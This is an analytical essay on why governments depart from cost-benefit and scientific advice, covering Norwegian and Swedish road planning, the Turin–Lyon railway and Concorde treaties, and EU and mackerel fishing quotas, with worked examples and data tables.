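Swedish civil servants paid more attention to the benefit-cost ratio when a project was expensive. Politicians responded to it weakly, and only for small projects, where a mistake costs least. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect which projects the road administration or the government chose.

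The researchers also found that governments in both countries tended to favour regions where they had strong electoral support. In Norway this probably had little effect. The planning researcher Tore Sager compared the road directorate's proposals for 2014–2023 with the government's plan and found that the government had added or removed under 4 per cent of projects. With so few changes, ministers cannot have redirected much money to their voters at that stage.

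Sager's comparison also changes where to look for an explanation, because Norway's experts had already set the cost-benefit results aside before the list reached a minister, whereas Sweden's planners and politicians chose differently from each other.

### How Norwegian politicians used the figures

In 1995 Nyborg and a colleague, Inger Spangen, interviewed all 16 people who had sat on the Norwegian parliament's transport committee when it considered the road plan for 1994–97. Most found cost-benefit analysis useful, but apparently not for ranking projects. They looked more closely at a project if its benefit-cost ratio was unusual, but they relied much more on news of local conflicts to decide which projects needed a closer look. Nyborg could identify only 5 members whose attitude to a specific project had been affected by the analysis. She may have missed others, since the interviews took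 place two years after the committee considered the plan and many members had forgotten the projects she asked about.

The plan contained 17 new projects whose estimated benefits did not cover their construction costs. Together they would cost more than 2 billion kroner. The committee approved all of them, though one member objected to one project.

A bridge and tunnel to the island of Ytre Bremanger, which had 1,800 inhabitants, would return about 20 øre for each krone spent on construction. Two Conservative members noticed the low figure and disliked the project. One kept quiet out of respect for local opinion. The other heard informally that the minister would push hard to get it through, and decided that the project was too small to be worth a political conflict.

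The committee also approved a tunnel to the island of Magerøya, in the far north, though 11 of the 16 told Nyborg they opposed it or had doubts. The tunnel would return about 50 øre per krone spent. A Labour member said a prominent party colleague had promised it during an election campaign. A Conservative said it survived because there were "no better alternatives in Finnmark county", which makes sense only if Finnmark was going to get a project regardless of the figures.

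Some members rejected the method itself, and members generally seemed to agree that it was poorly suited to short stretches of a trunk road. A better explanation of the ratio would not have changed their minds. It would not have helped with Bremanger either, where two members understood the figure and still did nothing.

### Local influence and national money

*Highway investment planning* (Sager 2015) traces the problem to how projects begin. Municipalities and counties propose most of the national roads, and planning law gives the municipal council power over the exact route. The state and toll-paying drivers cover the cost. A council therefore has a strong incentive to seek the largest local benefit, with little regard for the national total. It may also ask for expensive extras, such as a tunnel to avoid noise, because it doesn't have to pay for them.

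The road administration's regional offices take up many of these proposals. Each office has a budget to fill, and the directorate makes the national list mainly by combining the five regional lists. According to Sager, politicians agree on the need for regional balance but not on any criterion for rejecting a project. A road with a poor benefit-cost ratio is therefore very likely to be built eventually if local politicians keep supporting it through a few four-year plans.

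Equal treatment of regions can leave all of them worse off. Suppose counties A, B and C share the cost of every road equally, and each wants a road that costs 9 and is worth 7 to its own residents. Every road is a net loss of 2, but a county gains from its own because it gets 7 and pays only 3. If A and B agree to support each other's roads, each gets 7 and pays 6, while C pays 6 and gets nothing. C then insists on a road as well, and each county pays 9 and gets 7. No county will drop its own road while it still has to pay for the others, because it would then lose 6 instead of 2.

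Economists call such deals vote trading. Norwegian politicians may not need to make them explicitly, because the custom of sharing money among counties has the same effect. Nyborg reports that each county's share stayed fairly similar from plan to plan, and that it was politically very difficult to suggest changing the shares. Sager cites earlier work by Rune Elvik, who found that regional politics and fairness influenced the division between counties much more than cost-benefit results did.

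Experts could still have said which projects were poor value, but the directorate anticipates what ministers will accept. Consultants reported in 2006 that even the transport ministry wanted the directorate to state its professional view more clearly before compromising. In an earlier version of their paper, Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2014) similarly urged civil servants to keep preparing efficient proposals even if politicians mostly care about other things.

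The growing number of official criteria makes it harder to tell what the experts think. Experts must consider the environment, safety, accessibility, land use and business as well as net benefit, with no fixed weights. Sager points out that balancing such goals is unavoidably political, and that almost any project can be defended by citing one of them. The government's plans give technical reasons for each unprofitable project and never mention local pressure or bargaining between parties.

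A calculation by the transport plan's secretariat makes those technical reasons look weak. It compared the government's selection for 2014–2023 with the most profitable set of projects. The profitable set would have brought about 40 billion kroner more in net benefits and done at least as well on safety, climate, business and the protection of unique nature, though it would have used more farmland. That leaves regional balance as the most plausible reason for the government's choices. It is a legitimate aim, and ministers could have defended it openly and let voters judge whether it was worth 40 billion kroner.

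### Does geography explain it?

Perhaps Norway builds so many unprofitable roads because few profitable ones are available. Norway has a longer coastline than Sweden and about 300 peaks above 2,000 metres, compared with Sweden's 11, so roads cost more to build there. It also has fewer people per square kilometre, so fewer drivers benefit from each road.

Halse and Fridstrøm (2019), in *Explaining low economic return on road investments*, tested this with 267 candidate projects for the plan from 2010 and 220 for the plan from 2014. They compared each project's ratio with the terrain, climate and location of its municipality.

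| Feature of the municipality | Change in a project's ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 100 metres more between lowest and highest ground | −0.03 to −0.05 |
| On the coast | −0.22 to −0.40 |
| One degree warmer on average | +0.04 to +0.08 |
| 0.1 higher on a 0-to-1 index of closeness to cities | +0.15 to +0.24 |

Together with the other measured characteristics, these effects account for between a fifth and a third of the variation in returns. Geography therefore explains well why many Norwegian roads have low returns, but not why the authorities choose those roads over better ones. Sager notes that there were enough profitable candidates to use the entire road budget.

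Halse and Fridstrøm show that regional balance means giving up some net benefit. If Norway had built every candidate project whose estimated benefits exceeded its costs, the fifth of the population living in the least central areas would have received little investment. Under the transport agencies' proposal for 2014–2023, they received the most.

But regional balance cannot be the whole explanation. It might oblige the government to build something in Finnmark, but the government could still pick the best project there. According to Sager, the economist James Odeck examined the 1990–93 plan in six counties and found that projects with better ratios were no more likely to be chosen, even within the same county. In a later study, which Eliasson and Lundberg cite, Odeck found that the ratio had no significant effect on selection in 11 of 15 regions. Oil wealth is not a convincing explanation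 either, since the pattern already existed in the late 1980s, when Norway had only begun to earn large sums from oil.

The electoral system may once have contributed. Finnmark, in the north, has fewer than 11,000 voters per seat in parliament, while Oslo has more than 24,000, so parties used to have good reason to court northern voters. In 1989 Norway introduced extra seats that bring each party's total into line with its national vote, which removed most of that incentive. Road spending in the over-represented districts then fell relative to the others, at least until 2000, although Halse and Fridstrøm do not claim the reform caused the fall.

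Halse and Fridstrøm also describe the textbook solution, which is to build the most valuable roads and compensate the regions that go without. In the three-county example, each county would rather have 8 in cash than a road worth 7, and the treasury would save 1 on each road. But they question whether effective policies for compensating regions exist. Without such policies, a council that gives up a bad road is likely to get nothing in return.

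### Were the estimates right?

Politicians might be justified in ignoring a cost-benefit analysis if it is poor. Members of the Norwegian parliament complain that the analyses omit wider benefits to the economy and discount the future too heavily. Including those benefits and discounting less would make many roads look better, but would not necessarily change their ranking. Andersson and colleagues cite two studies showing that the ranking of Swedish projects hardly depends on the exact values put on time, accidents and other effects.

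The known errors mostly make projects look better than they are. In a sample of about 100 Swedish projects, the final cost exceeded the contract price by 22 per cent on average, and the cost estimate for one large railway rose from 35 to 55 billion kronor. Andersson and colleagues complain that Swedish authorities show little interest in how finished projects turn out. This makes it hard to say how often politicians were right to override the analysts.

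### What has changed

Norway requires outside experts to review public projects costing more than 750 million kroner, first when the government chooses a general solution and again before parliament funds them. The first review must compare at least two solutions with doing nothing. That review was already in place when Sager described how little the ratios mattered, though it should stop the worst ideas. For the 2018–2027 plan, the ministry told its agencies to explain more clearly why they departed from profitability. In 2015 a government commission on productivity asked for a binding rule giving net benefits more weight. The government also set up a state company, Nye Veier, to build selected main roads more cheaply.

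None of this had solved the problem by the end of the decade. Sager's later article, *Why don't cost-benefit results count for more?* (2016), still describes priorities that differ greatly from the analysts' findings. In 2019 Halse and Fridstrøm reported that a large majority of planned Norwegian road projects had a negative net present value.

Sweden merged its road and rail agencies in 2010, ending their rivalry over whose projects looked better. SNS's *Konjunkturrådets rapport 2016* (2016) points out that parliament has repeatedly made economic efficiency a goal of transport policy, whichever parties had the majority, and calls for practice to match that goal. But Andersson and colleagues describe the final choice of projects as opaque horse-trading.

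They nevertheless credit analysis with delaying Sweden's largest railway project, a high-speed network linking Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö. Industry groups and cities that expected stations lobbied for it, and around 2008 it seemed to have majority support in parliament. The estimated cost then quadrupled from about 100 billion kronor. Three official studies between 2009 and 2016 found that the costs exceeded the benefits, and some parties cited them as their own support weakened. In 2016 the government still told planners to include parts of the network in the next plan. A new government stopped planning the high-speed lines in December 2022.

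## The Turin–Lyon railway and Concorde

Sweden could stop planning its high-speed lines in 2022 because it had not promised them to anyone abroad. Italy was much less free to cancel the new railway from Turin to Lyon. By the time a government with doubts about the line took office in June 2018, Italy had signed treaties with France to build it, the European Union was paying part of the cost, and preliminary tunnelling had begun.

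The core of the project is a tunnel of about 57 kilometres under the Alps. The existing line climbs to a higher tunnel that suits only short, light freight trains. Supporters wanted the new line to move freight from trucks to rail. It would also save long-distance passengers about an hour.

In Italy's new coalition, the League, led by Matteo Salvini, supported the line, while the Five Star Movement included many of its opponents. In their coalition contract, the parties promised only to discuss the whole project again within the agreement with France. Danilo Toninelli, the Five Star transport minister, openly opposed the line. He asked a group led by Marco Ponti, a retired professor of applied economics, for a new cost-benefit analysis.

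### What Ponti's group found

Ponti, Beria and colleagues (2019), in *Analisi costi-benefici del nuovo collegamento ferroviario Torino-Lione*, estimated a net present value of about −€7.0 billion with traffic they considered realistic. With the traffic forecasts from an official 2011 analysis, which they did not believe, they got −€7.8 billion. Both figures cover gains and losses across Europe and use a discount rate of 3 per cent. They leave out €1.4 billion the builders had already spent, because no decision could recover it. With that money included, the figures are −€7.9 billion and −€8.8 billion.

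| Item (€ million, present value) | "Realistic" traffic | 2011 traffic forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction still to come, less the tunnel's remaining value after 30 years | −7,658 | −7,658 |
| Maintenance | −222 | −222 |
| Lost fuel duty | −1,619 | −6,128 |
| Lost motorway tolls, less savings on road wear | −2,913 | −7,962 |
| Less pollution, noise, climate damage and accidents | +1,785 | +6,546 |
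| Less road congestion | +1,000 | +2,017 |
| Gains to freight customers | +1,370 | +2,259 |
| Gains to passengers | +1,218 | +2,864 |
| Gains to rail operators | +44 | +479 |
| **Net present value** | **−6,995** | **−7,805** |

The 2011 analysis had found a net benefit of €12.1 billion using Italian values. It projected that freight through this part of the Alps would reach two and a half times its 2017 level by 2035. A forecast made in 2000 had put freight in 2015 at 51 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 22 million. Ponti and colleagues also accused the 2011 analysts of counting the same savings twice, once as a gain to rail users and again as trucking costs avoided.

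Even their "realistic" scenario assumed that rail freight on the route would grow from 2.7 million tonnes in 2017 to 25.2 million in 2059. They also made no allowance for cost overruns, although they cited research showing that rail projects exceed their budgets by 45 per cent on average. A 20 per cent overrun would have lowered the result to −€8.3 billion.

Stopping the project would have required €347 million to make the finished tunnels safe and restore the sites, and might have required up to €1.5 billion for safety work in the old tunnel. Counting all of these avoided costs as benefits raises the project's net present value to −€5.7 billion.

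### The dispute over fuel duty and tolls

The analysis counted lost fuel duty as a cost of the railway, and the line did worse when more freight used it. Many people found the first result absurd and the second stranger still, but both follow from how heavily Italy and France charge trucks. Ponti and colleagues estimated that fuel duty and tolls were about 80 per cent higher than the cost of the road wear and harm to others that the trucks caused.

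Suppose a haulier charges 100 to take a load over the Alps. Duty and tolls make up 40 of that, and the truck also does 20 worth of harm through pollution, noise and accidents. The tunnel lets a rail company offer the journey for 95, all of which goes on crews, wagons, electricity and other real costs. The shipper switches and gains 5. Other people avoid harm worth 20, but the treasury and the motorway company lose 40, so society is 15 worse off. This is because the train uses resources worth 95, while the truck used resources worth 60 and did harm worth 20, a total of 80.

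Critics replied that a tax is only a transfer, so losing it cannot be a cost. Transfers do cancel out, but only if the analyst removes them from both sides. The shipper gains 5 only because the price of the truck includes 40 in duty and tolls. Without them, the shipper would pay 95 for rail instead of 60 for the truck, a loss of 35. Adding the 20 of harm avoided again gives a total of −15.

Massiani (2023), in *Expertise économique et grandes infrastructures*, makes this argument in general form and concludes that the method used by Ponti's group was sound. He also finds that the European Union's official guide to cost-benefit analysis contradicts itself. Under the guide, analysts should leave lost duty out of the costs, but its formula for users' gains still includes the duty they save. Italian rules refer analysts to that guide on questions the national guide doesn't cover, so Ponti's group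 had to either follow a faulty instruction or appear to break the rules.

The dispute divided the ministry's own experts. Pierluigi Coppola, a transport engineer who had worked with the group, did not sign the report. His *Nota sulla Analisi costi-benefici del nuovo collegamento ferroviario Torino-Lione* (Coppola, 2019) listed the points on which the experts had failed to agree, in order of their effect on the result, starting with fuel duty.

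Leaving out both lost duty and lost tolls, as some critics wanted, would change the result to about −€2.5 billion with realistic traffic and +€6.3 billion with the 2011 forecast. To make the line worthwhile, the critics needed both their accounting rule and the old forecast. The 2011 analysis, whose favourable result supporters liked to cite, also included €7.0 billion in losses to governments and €9.5 billion in losses to motorway operators.

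Other criticisms were weaker. Opponents said the report counted only half of users' benefits, but analysts do credit people who switch to rail with half of the fall in its cost, because their gains range from nearly all of that fall to almost nothing, depending on how close they already were to switching. A higher carbon price would not have justified the line either. Ponti and colleagues estimated that moving over a third of the cross-border freight to rail would save about 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so an extra €100 per tonne would add only €50 million a year to the line's benefits.

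Massiani thinks the group's real mistake was to assess whether the railway was worth finishing for Europe, when the Italian government had to decide whether to finish it for Italy. The government later commissioned a calculation for Italy alone but never published it. One of the report's authors told Massiani that the result was still negative.

### What refusal would have cost Italy

Italy had committed itself in stages. It signed an agreement with France in January 2012, which officials described in a parliamentary paper on its ratification as political and programmatic, with the costs to follow in a later protocol (Camera dei Deputati, 2013). A further treaty, on starting the main works, came into force on 1 March 2017 (Osservatorio per l'asse ferroviario Torino Lione, *Contributi tecnico ambientali per una corretta valutazione economica*, 2018). By then Italy could no longer leave just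 by declining to sign.

BloombergQuint's *Italy Study to Show $10 Billion Rail Link to France Isn't Viable* reports that the French transport minister, Elisabeth Borne, had told Italy to decide on the railway by the beginning of 2019. The project's administrators said that withdrawing would cost Italy €2 billion, though they had an incentive to favour a high figure.

In January 2019 the European Union said it was ready to raise its share of the cost to 50 per cent. It also hinted that it might withdraw funding. The day after the report came out, a Commission spokesman said there was no deadline for stopping the existing funds, but that the risks grew as delays accumulated, according to ANSA's *Clarify TAV cost-benefit analysis EU asks Italy* (2019).

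Pressure of this kind can make a losing project worthwhile for one government. Suppose finishing a tunnel costs 100 and brings benefits of 60, split equally between countries A and B. An outside fund pays 40 of the cost, A pays 35 and B pays 25.

| Choice | A | B | Outside fund | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish, fund pays 40 | −5 | +5 | −40 | −40 |
| Finish, fund pays 52 and A pays 28 | +2 | +10 | −52 | −40 |
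| Stop, no damages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop, A pays B damages of 20 | −20 | +20 | 0 | 0 |

A leaves if it can do so without penalty, but stays if it would owe damages of 20, because losing 5 is better than losing 20. If the fund pays more, A stays willingly. In either case the tunnel still loses 40 overall, and only A's own gain or loss has changed.

Sealing half-built tunnels uses labour and concrete, so its cost belongs in the social balance, and Ponti's group was right to deduct it. Damages that Italy paid to France don't belong there, because France would gain exactly what Italy lost. They would matter a great deal to an Italian minister, but they wouldn't make the railway more useful.

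European funding was a side payment that kept a bad project going. In the example, the fund would save 40 if both countries stopped, so it could afford to pay them to stop, but it would do so only if the people who run it wanted to save the money. The Commission wanted the tunnel as a link in a European transport network, and the taxpayers across Europe who would have saved money were not represented in the talks.

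### Conte's decision

Salvini rejected the analysis within days, saying that "the faster people and goods travel, the better" (ANSA, *Salvini not convinced by TAV analysis*, 2019). Five Star had opposed the line long before the study and would have kept opposing it whatever the study found. Both parties used or attacked the study to defend positions they already held.

The prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, an independent whom Five Star had proposed for the post, did change his position. In March 2019 he said he would fight against the line if Italy were starting from nothing. On 23 July he announced that it would go ahead, saying that stopping would cost much more than finishing. He said the European Union was now willing to pay 55 per cent of the tunnel's cost, and that only parliament could decide to withdraw.

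Whether he was right about the costs depends on which estimates are used. Under the 2012 agreement, Italy pays 57.9 per cent of the cross-border section's cost that European grants don't cover. Ponti and colleagues put the remaining cost of that section at €9.6 billion. Italy would pay about €3.3 billion if European grants covered 40 per cent of that, or €2.5 billion if they covered 55 per cent. The administrators put the cost of stopping at €2 billion, but it could reach €3.5 billion if Italy also had to pay for the most expensive work on the old tunnel.

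Conte's claim holds if stopping cost Italy €3.5 billion and finishing cost €2.5 billion. But the plan also included €1.9 billion of work on the Italian approach to the tunnel, which would bring the cost of finishing to €4.4 billion unless Europe helped with that too. Ponti's group had found that the line's benefits in use, less the lost duty and tolls, came to only €0.9 billion for the whole of Europe. Even if Italy received all of that, finishing would have a net cost of €3.5 billion, the same as stopping. These are rough sums, and they ignore discounting and the tunnel's value after 30 years, both of which favour finishing. Conte's claim was plausible for the Italian treasury, but it depended on high estimates of the cost of leaving.

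The League had also overtaken Five Star in votes since the coalition took office. In the European elections of May 2019 the League won 34 per cent and Five Star 17 per cent, almost the reverse of their shares in the national election a year earlier. To cancel the line, Conte would have had to go against the League, which could bring down his government at any time.

Five Star put a motion against the railway to the Senate anyway. On 7 August the Senate rejected it by 181 votes to 110, then, with the League's support, passed several motions in favour of the line. The next day Salvini declared the coalition finished. The vote gave him an occasion, though his lead in the polls was probably the stronger reason. Five Star then formed a government with the Democratic Party, which also wanted the railway.

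The analysis seems to have persuaded few people. Massiani notes that support for the line in opinion polls rose during the dispute. He attributes the analysis's poor reception partly to the group's origins, since a minister who opposed the project had appointed the group and at least three of its members had already criticised the line. He does not think this shows bias, because members who wanted to please everyone could easily have said that the line had been a mistake but was now worth finishing.

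In 2024 TELT, the company that France and Italy set up to build the tunnel, raised its estimate for the cross-border section from €8.6 billion to €11.1 billion in 2012 prices, or about €14.7 billion in current prices. This 29 per cent rise is larger than the overrun Ponti's group tested. The tunnel is now due to open in 2033, about three years later than the group assumed.

Supporters gained one good argument in August 2023, when a landslide in the French Alps closed the existing railway for 19 months. A second route would have kept trains running, and the benefits in the 2019 analysis don't include the value of a backup route. Nobody can check the traffic forecasts, which matter more, until the tunnel has been open for some years.

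### Concorde

Britain faced a similar choice in 1964, with a stricter treaty and no outside funding to reduce the cost. In November 1962 it had agreed with France to develop a supersonic airliner. Article 1 of the agreement, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*, commits the two governments to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally. Ministers had an estimate of £150–170 million for the two countries' total development costs, but no cost-benefit analysis comparable with Ponti's.

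The Concorde treaty had no break clause. Hansard records a minister confirming this in 1973 and adding that the treaty did not specify how far costs had to rise before the aircraft counted as a new design. Neither side therefore had a right to withdraw over a cost overrun, however large. By most accounts, the British had wanted no break clause because they feared that the French would withdraw.

Harold Macmillan's government was also applying to join the Common Market, and it hoped a joint aircraft would show that Britain was a serious European partner. President de Gaulle vetoed the application less than seven weeks after the signing. If Britain agreed to Concorde partly to win French goodwill, it had committed itself before France decided on the application and could not take the commitment back.

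Labour won the election of October 1964 and inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit. By then, the estimated cost of Concorde had reached about £275 million. The new government tried to cancel it along with other expensive prestige projects, according to *A Treaty too Far?*, a history of the episode. It then discovered that the agreement was an international treaty, not a commercial contract, so leaving might bring heavy financial penalties.

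According to Hansard, the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told the Commons in November that the agreement did not provide for indemnities if it ended. This left the cost of withdrawing uncertain, because a court would have to set the amount. Anyone drafting an agreement between governments, including those who have proposed treaties on frontier AI, must choose whether to fix that cost in advance.

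Prime Minister Harold Wilson wrote in his memoirs that, according to the legal advice, if Britain withdrew from Concorde, France could take it to the International Court and would almost certainly win. France could then build the aircraft alone, and the court would probably make Britain pay half the cost without receiving any share of the result. Withdrawing could therefore save Britain nothing, since it would owe half the cost either way.

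The advice may have been too pessimistic. According to a later ministerial answer in Hansard, the treaty did not cover one partner carrying on alone, so it was unclear whether Britain would owe half the cost of a purely French aircraft. France might also have accepted a smaller sum to avoid years of litigation. But the British government was already short of foreign currency and still needed French cooperation on other aircraft and on Europe, so it had good reason not to take the risk. In January 1965 Jenkins announced that Britain would honour the treaty.

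Less than three months later, the same government cancelled the TSR-2, a British bomber that had also become far too expensive. This suggests how much difference the treaty made, although the comparison is imperfect because the air force could hope to buy an American aircraft instead. The United States had no foreign partner to compensate for its own supersonic airliner, a rival to Concorde, and Congress stopped funding it in 1971 after the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

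When Wilson returned to office in 1974, he again considered cancelling Concorde. In July, the same month his government dropped the planned airport at Maplin, he and the French president agreed to limit production to 16 aircraft. Only 14 entered airline service, all with the two countries' state-owned airlines.

Development cost more than £1.1 billion in the end. Prices roughly tripled between 1962 and the mid-1970s, but the cost at least doubled even after adjusting for inflation. Britain's half came to over £550 million. A settlement in 1964 at half the official estimate, then less than £140 million, would have cost Britain less than carrying on did, though ministers thought it no better. Conte made the same kind of comparison in 2019, when he weighed the cost of leaving against an estimate for finishing that has since risen by more than a quarter.

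## Fishing quotas in the north-east Atlantic

Governments around the north-east Atlantic bargain over fishing quotas every year, whereas ministers faced decisions on Concorde and the Turin–Lyon tunnel only a few times. Scientists tell the governments beforehand how much their fleets can safely catch, so researchers can measure the gap between this advice and the deal in tonnes each year.

This biological advice gives the catch that a stock can bear but doesn't estimate gains and losses in money, so exceeding it is not the same as rejecting a cost-benefit finding. Separate economic studies estimate the income lost through overfishing. The New Economics Foundation's *Landing the Blame* (2017), a campaign briefing by a British think tank, claims that rebuilding the depleted stocks in EU waters would bring in an extra €1.6 billion a year and create over 20,000 jobs. EU sea fisheries were worth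 about €6.8 billion at the time, according to *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016), an academic study partly written at the same think tank.

The €1.6 billion is the revenue once stocks have recovered. It leaves out the cost of catching the extra fish and the income fleets would give up until then. The minister who imposes that loss may be out of office by the time the stocks recover.

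### How advice becomes a catch limit

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, estimates the size of each stock from surveys, tagged fish and reported catches, and forecasts how different catches would affect it. Its usual target is maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that fleets can take year after year without depleting the stock.

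The European Commission consults fishing and environmental groups, negotiates with non-EU countries over shared stocks, and proposes catch limits. Fisheries ministers then meet in private for about three days and set the legally binding limits. They decide by qualified majority, so no single minister has a veto.

Each country receives a fixed percentage of each EU limit, based on its past catches, so ministers do not have to negotiate shares every year. But a minister who wants more fish usually has to get the limit raised for everyone. All the countries that fish a stock gain from a higher limit that year, and the people who would lose later take no part in the negotiations. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister quoted by Carpenter and colleagues, said the arguments "are not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

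### How far ministers exceeded the advice

Carpenter and colleagues compared EU catch limits with scientific advice from 2001 to 2015. They collected about 3,000 decisions and found matching advice for roughly half. Ministers set about seven in ten of these limits above the advice. The excess averaged 471,490 tonnes a year, or 20 per cent of the advised catch.

The excess of fishing limits over the advice fell from 33 per cent in 2001 to 7 per cent in 2015, but ministers continued to set about seven in ten limits above the advice.

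| Country | Average excess per year (tonnes) | Excess as share of advice | Average yearly change in quota that the advice implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 89,943 | 17% | +1% |
| United Kingdom | 77,077 | 20% | −9% |
| Spain | 53,367 | 37% | −23% |
| Portugal | 15,892 | 37% | −24% |
| Finland | 11,473 | 10% | +2% |

Denmark and the United Kingdom gained the most quota in tonnes, and Spain and Portugal gained the most relative to scientific advice. Spain and Portugal also faced the deepest recommended cuts. Carpenter and colleagues suspect a cycle in which high limits delay a stock's recovery, which leads scientists to recommend further cuts. If so, the countries that gained the most quota for one year may have gained nothing over a longer period.

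The figures do not show who pushed for the higher limits, since every country with a share of a stock gets the same percentage increase. Carpenter and colleagues think the main beneficiaries probably lobbied for them, but no one can check because the talks are secret. Allard and Bergman's *Fishing quotas and decision making in the EU* proposes a way to estimate each country's position from the outcomes, but these estimates are still inferences.

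### Did the 2013 law cause the improvement?

In December 2013 the EU adopted a law requiring sustainable fishing of all stocks, by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest. Its timing makes it a poor explanation for the smaller excess. Ministers set most of each year's limits in the preceding December, so the law could have influenced at most the last two of the fifteen years that Carpenter and colleagues studied, and they describe a slow improvement over the whole period.

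The first deadline did not bring a clear change either. LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) reports that ministers again set seven in ten catch limits for 2016 above the scientific advice, and that the total excess was 13 per cent, no improvement on the year before. The Commission counted 36 stocks with sustainable limits in both 2015 and 2016.

Another explanation is that the advice became easier to follow. An earlier study cited by Carpenter and colleagues found that between 1984 and 1992 ministers complied well only when the advised changes were small. Carpenter and colleagues' own figures show the same pattern across countries, as the excess was larger where scientists wanted deeper cuts. Some stocks were recovering by the early 2010s, which would have reduced the cuts that ministers had to accept. An EU reform in 2002 had also introduced multi-year recovery plans.

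The law may have had more effect later. In December 2025 ministers set 81 per cent of the limits for Atlantic stocks that the EU manages alone in line with sustainable-yield advice, according to the trade magazine World Fishing. Up to 2015, only about 30 per cent of limits were at or below the advice. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one includes stocks shared with other countries, but the difference is large.

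Even so, 81 per cent falls short of the duty, and the final deadline for meeting it had passed five years earlier. PelAC (2025), an advisory council of fishing and environmental groups, quotes the EU's own scientific committee reminding readers that the goal applies to every stock, not to the average. The European Commission (2025) refused to support that December's compromise on the Mediterranean because it considered the deal contrary to the region's management plan.

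Ministers still bargain over the hardest cases. For 2027 the Commission proposed cutting the limits for accidental catches of three depleted Baltic stocks by 45 to 88 per cent, according to 24Kurier's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r*, a Polish news report. Ministers kept the 2026 limits. The quantities are small, less than 1,500 tonnes in all, and ministers kept the ban on targeted fishing of these stocks. They also raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71 per cent, more than the 49 per cent the Commission had proposed, but The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* reports that the new limit was still below what scientists advised.

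The 2013 law therefore explains little of the fall up to 2015. It probably strengthened the Commission's negotiating position afterwards, but ministers continued to bargain.

### Mackerel and the unilateral quota

The EU can settle its own catch limits by a vote, but no authority can impose shares of the mackerel catch on all the parties that fish it. Mackerel migrate through the waters of the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Russia catches them in international waters.

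Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008. The Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. These figures come from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), which also shows that the parties have had no agreed set of quotas since 2010. Each party has declared its own quota, and the total has exceeded the advised catch every year since then.

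| Year | Advised catch (thousand tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Quotas above advice | Actual catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 18% | 1,032 |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 41% | 1,083 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 49% | 1,047 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 52% | 1,057 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 34% | 898 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 32% | 755 (estimate) |

Some of the declared quota is fish carried over from the year before, but actual catches have also exceeded the advice, by 39 per cent on average since 2010.

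A simple example shows why each government has an incentive to exceed the catch advice. Suppose six countries have equal stakes in a stock, and every tonne they take above the advice reduces future catches by the equivalent of 1.5 tonnes today. A country that takes one extra tonne bears a sixth of that loss, 0.25 tonnes, for a net gain of 0.75. The other five together lose 1.25. If all six take an extra tonne, each gains 1 tonne but loses 1.5, a net loss of 0.5. The same reasoning can apply to any hazard that several parties share, including one shared by AI developers.

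All six parties would be better off with a deal, but they have to agree on shares first. A country's unilateral quota is its disagreement outcome, the amount it will catch if the talks fail. A government that can take 120,000 tonnes without a deal has little reason to accept 50,000 with one, unless it fears for the stock. A high quota also builds a record of catches that the government can later cite as evidence of its customary share.

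The tactic seems to have worked. The Faroe Islands took less than 2 per cent of the catch in 2009, and Iceland less than 0.1 per cent in 2005. In a partial deal in December 2025, the Faroe Islands secured 12 per cent and Iceland 10.5 per cent. They also had a good argument, because mackerel had become much more common in northern waters. The area from the Norwegian Sea to Greenland supplied a tenth of the catch in 2006 and almost half in 2014, though the increase also reflects where the new fleets were fishing.

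Scientific advice still guided the size of the quotas. Between 2023 and 2025 the advised catch fell by 26 per cent, and the sum of the quotas fell by 36 per cent. The quotas stayed too high because governments had not agreed on how to share the catch.

### What happened to the stock

The weight of mackerel old enough to spawn fell from nearly 13 million tonnes in 2014 to less than 3 million in 2025, according to AFP's *EU ups mackerel quotas to match UK despite overfishing concerns* (2026). That is below the 3.07 million tonnes that ICES treats as the critical level, which is the smallest spawning stock known to have produced plenty of young fish.

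Overfishing was not the only cause of the decline. Two Norwegian scientists, Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug, told FiskerForum that the stock declined up to 2022 mainly because few young fish had joined it, although fleets had also caught more than scientists advised. An Icelandic MP and biologist, Sigurjón Thórðarson, argues in FiskerForum that a reassessment in 2025 showed the stock had long been much larger than scientists believed. ICES confirms that it raised its estimates, mostly because it changed its assumption about how many fish die naturally. But it also raised the critical level, and the stock was still below it. The reassessment weakens the claim that fishing alone caused the decline, but it does not show that the catches of 2025 were safe.

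### The deals for 2026 and 2027

For 2026, ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes, 70 per cent below its advice for 2025. It chose this limit to give the stock an even chance of being above the critical level in 2027. Its forecast also covered other catch levels.

| Catch in 2026 | Tonnes | Chance that the stock is below the critical level in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 39% |
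| ICES advice | 174,357 | 50% |
| ICES's usual formula for a small stock | 299,010 | 57% |
| Same as in 2025 | 755,143 | 79% |

On 15 December 2025 the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total catch of 299,010 tonnes. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives the four parties 79.45 per cent of that total, or about 237,600 tonnes, which is more than ICES had advised for all parties combined.

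The four governments had some scientific support, because they took the higher of two figures that scientists had calculated, which is easier to defend than a figure of their own. PelAC (2026) explains that one group of ICES scientists had wanted to predict the number of young fish using data from the years since 2014, while another chose the poorer years since 2017. According to PelAC, that change alone lowered the advised catch from 299,010 tonnes to 174,357. ICES warned that its forecast was sensitive to such assumptions.

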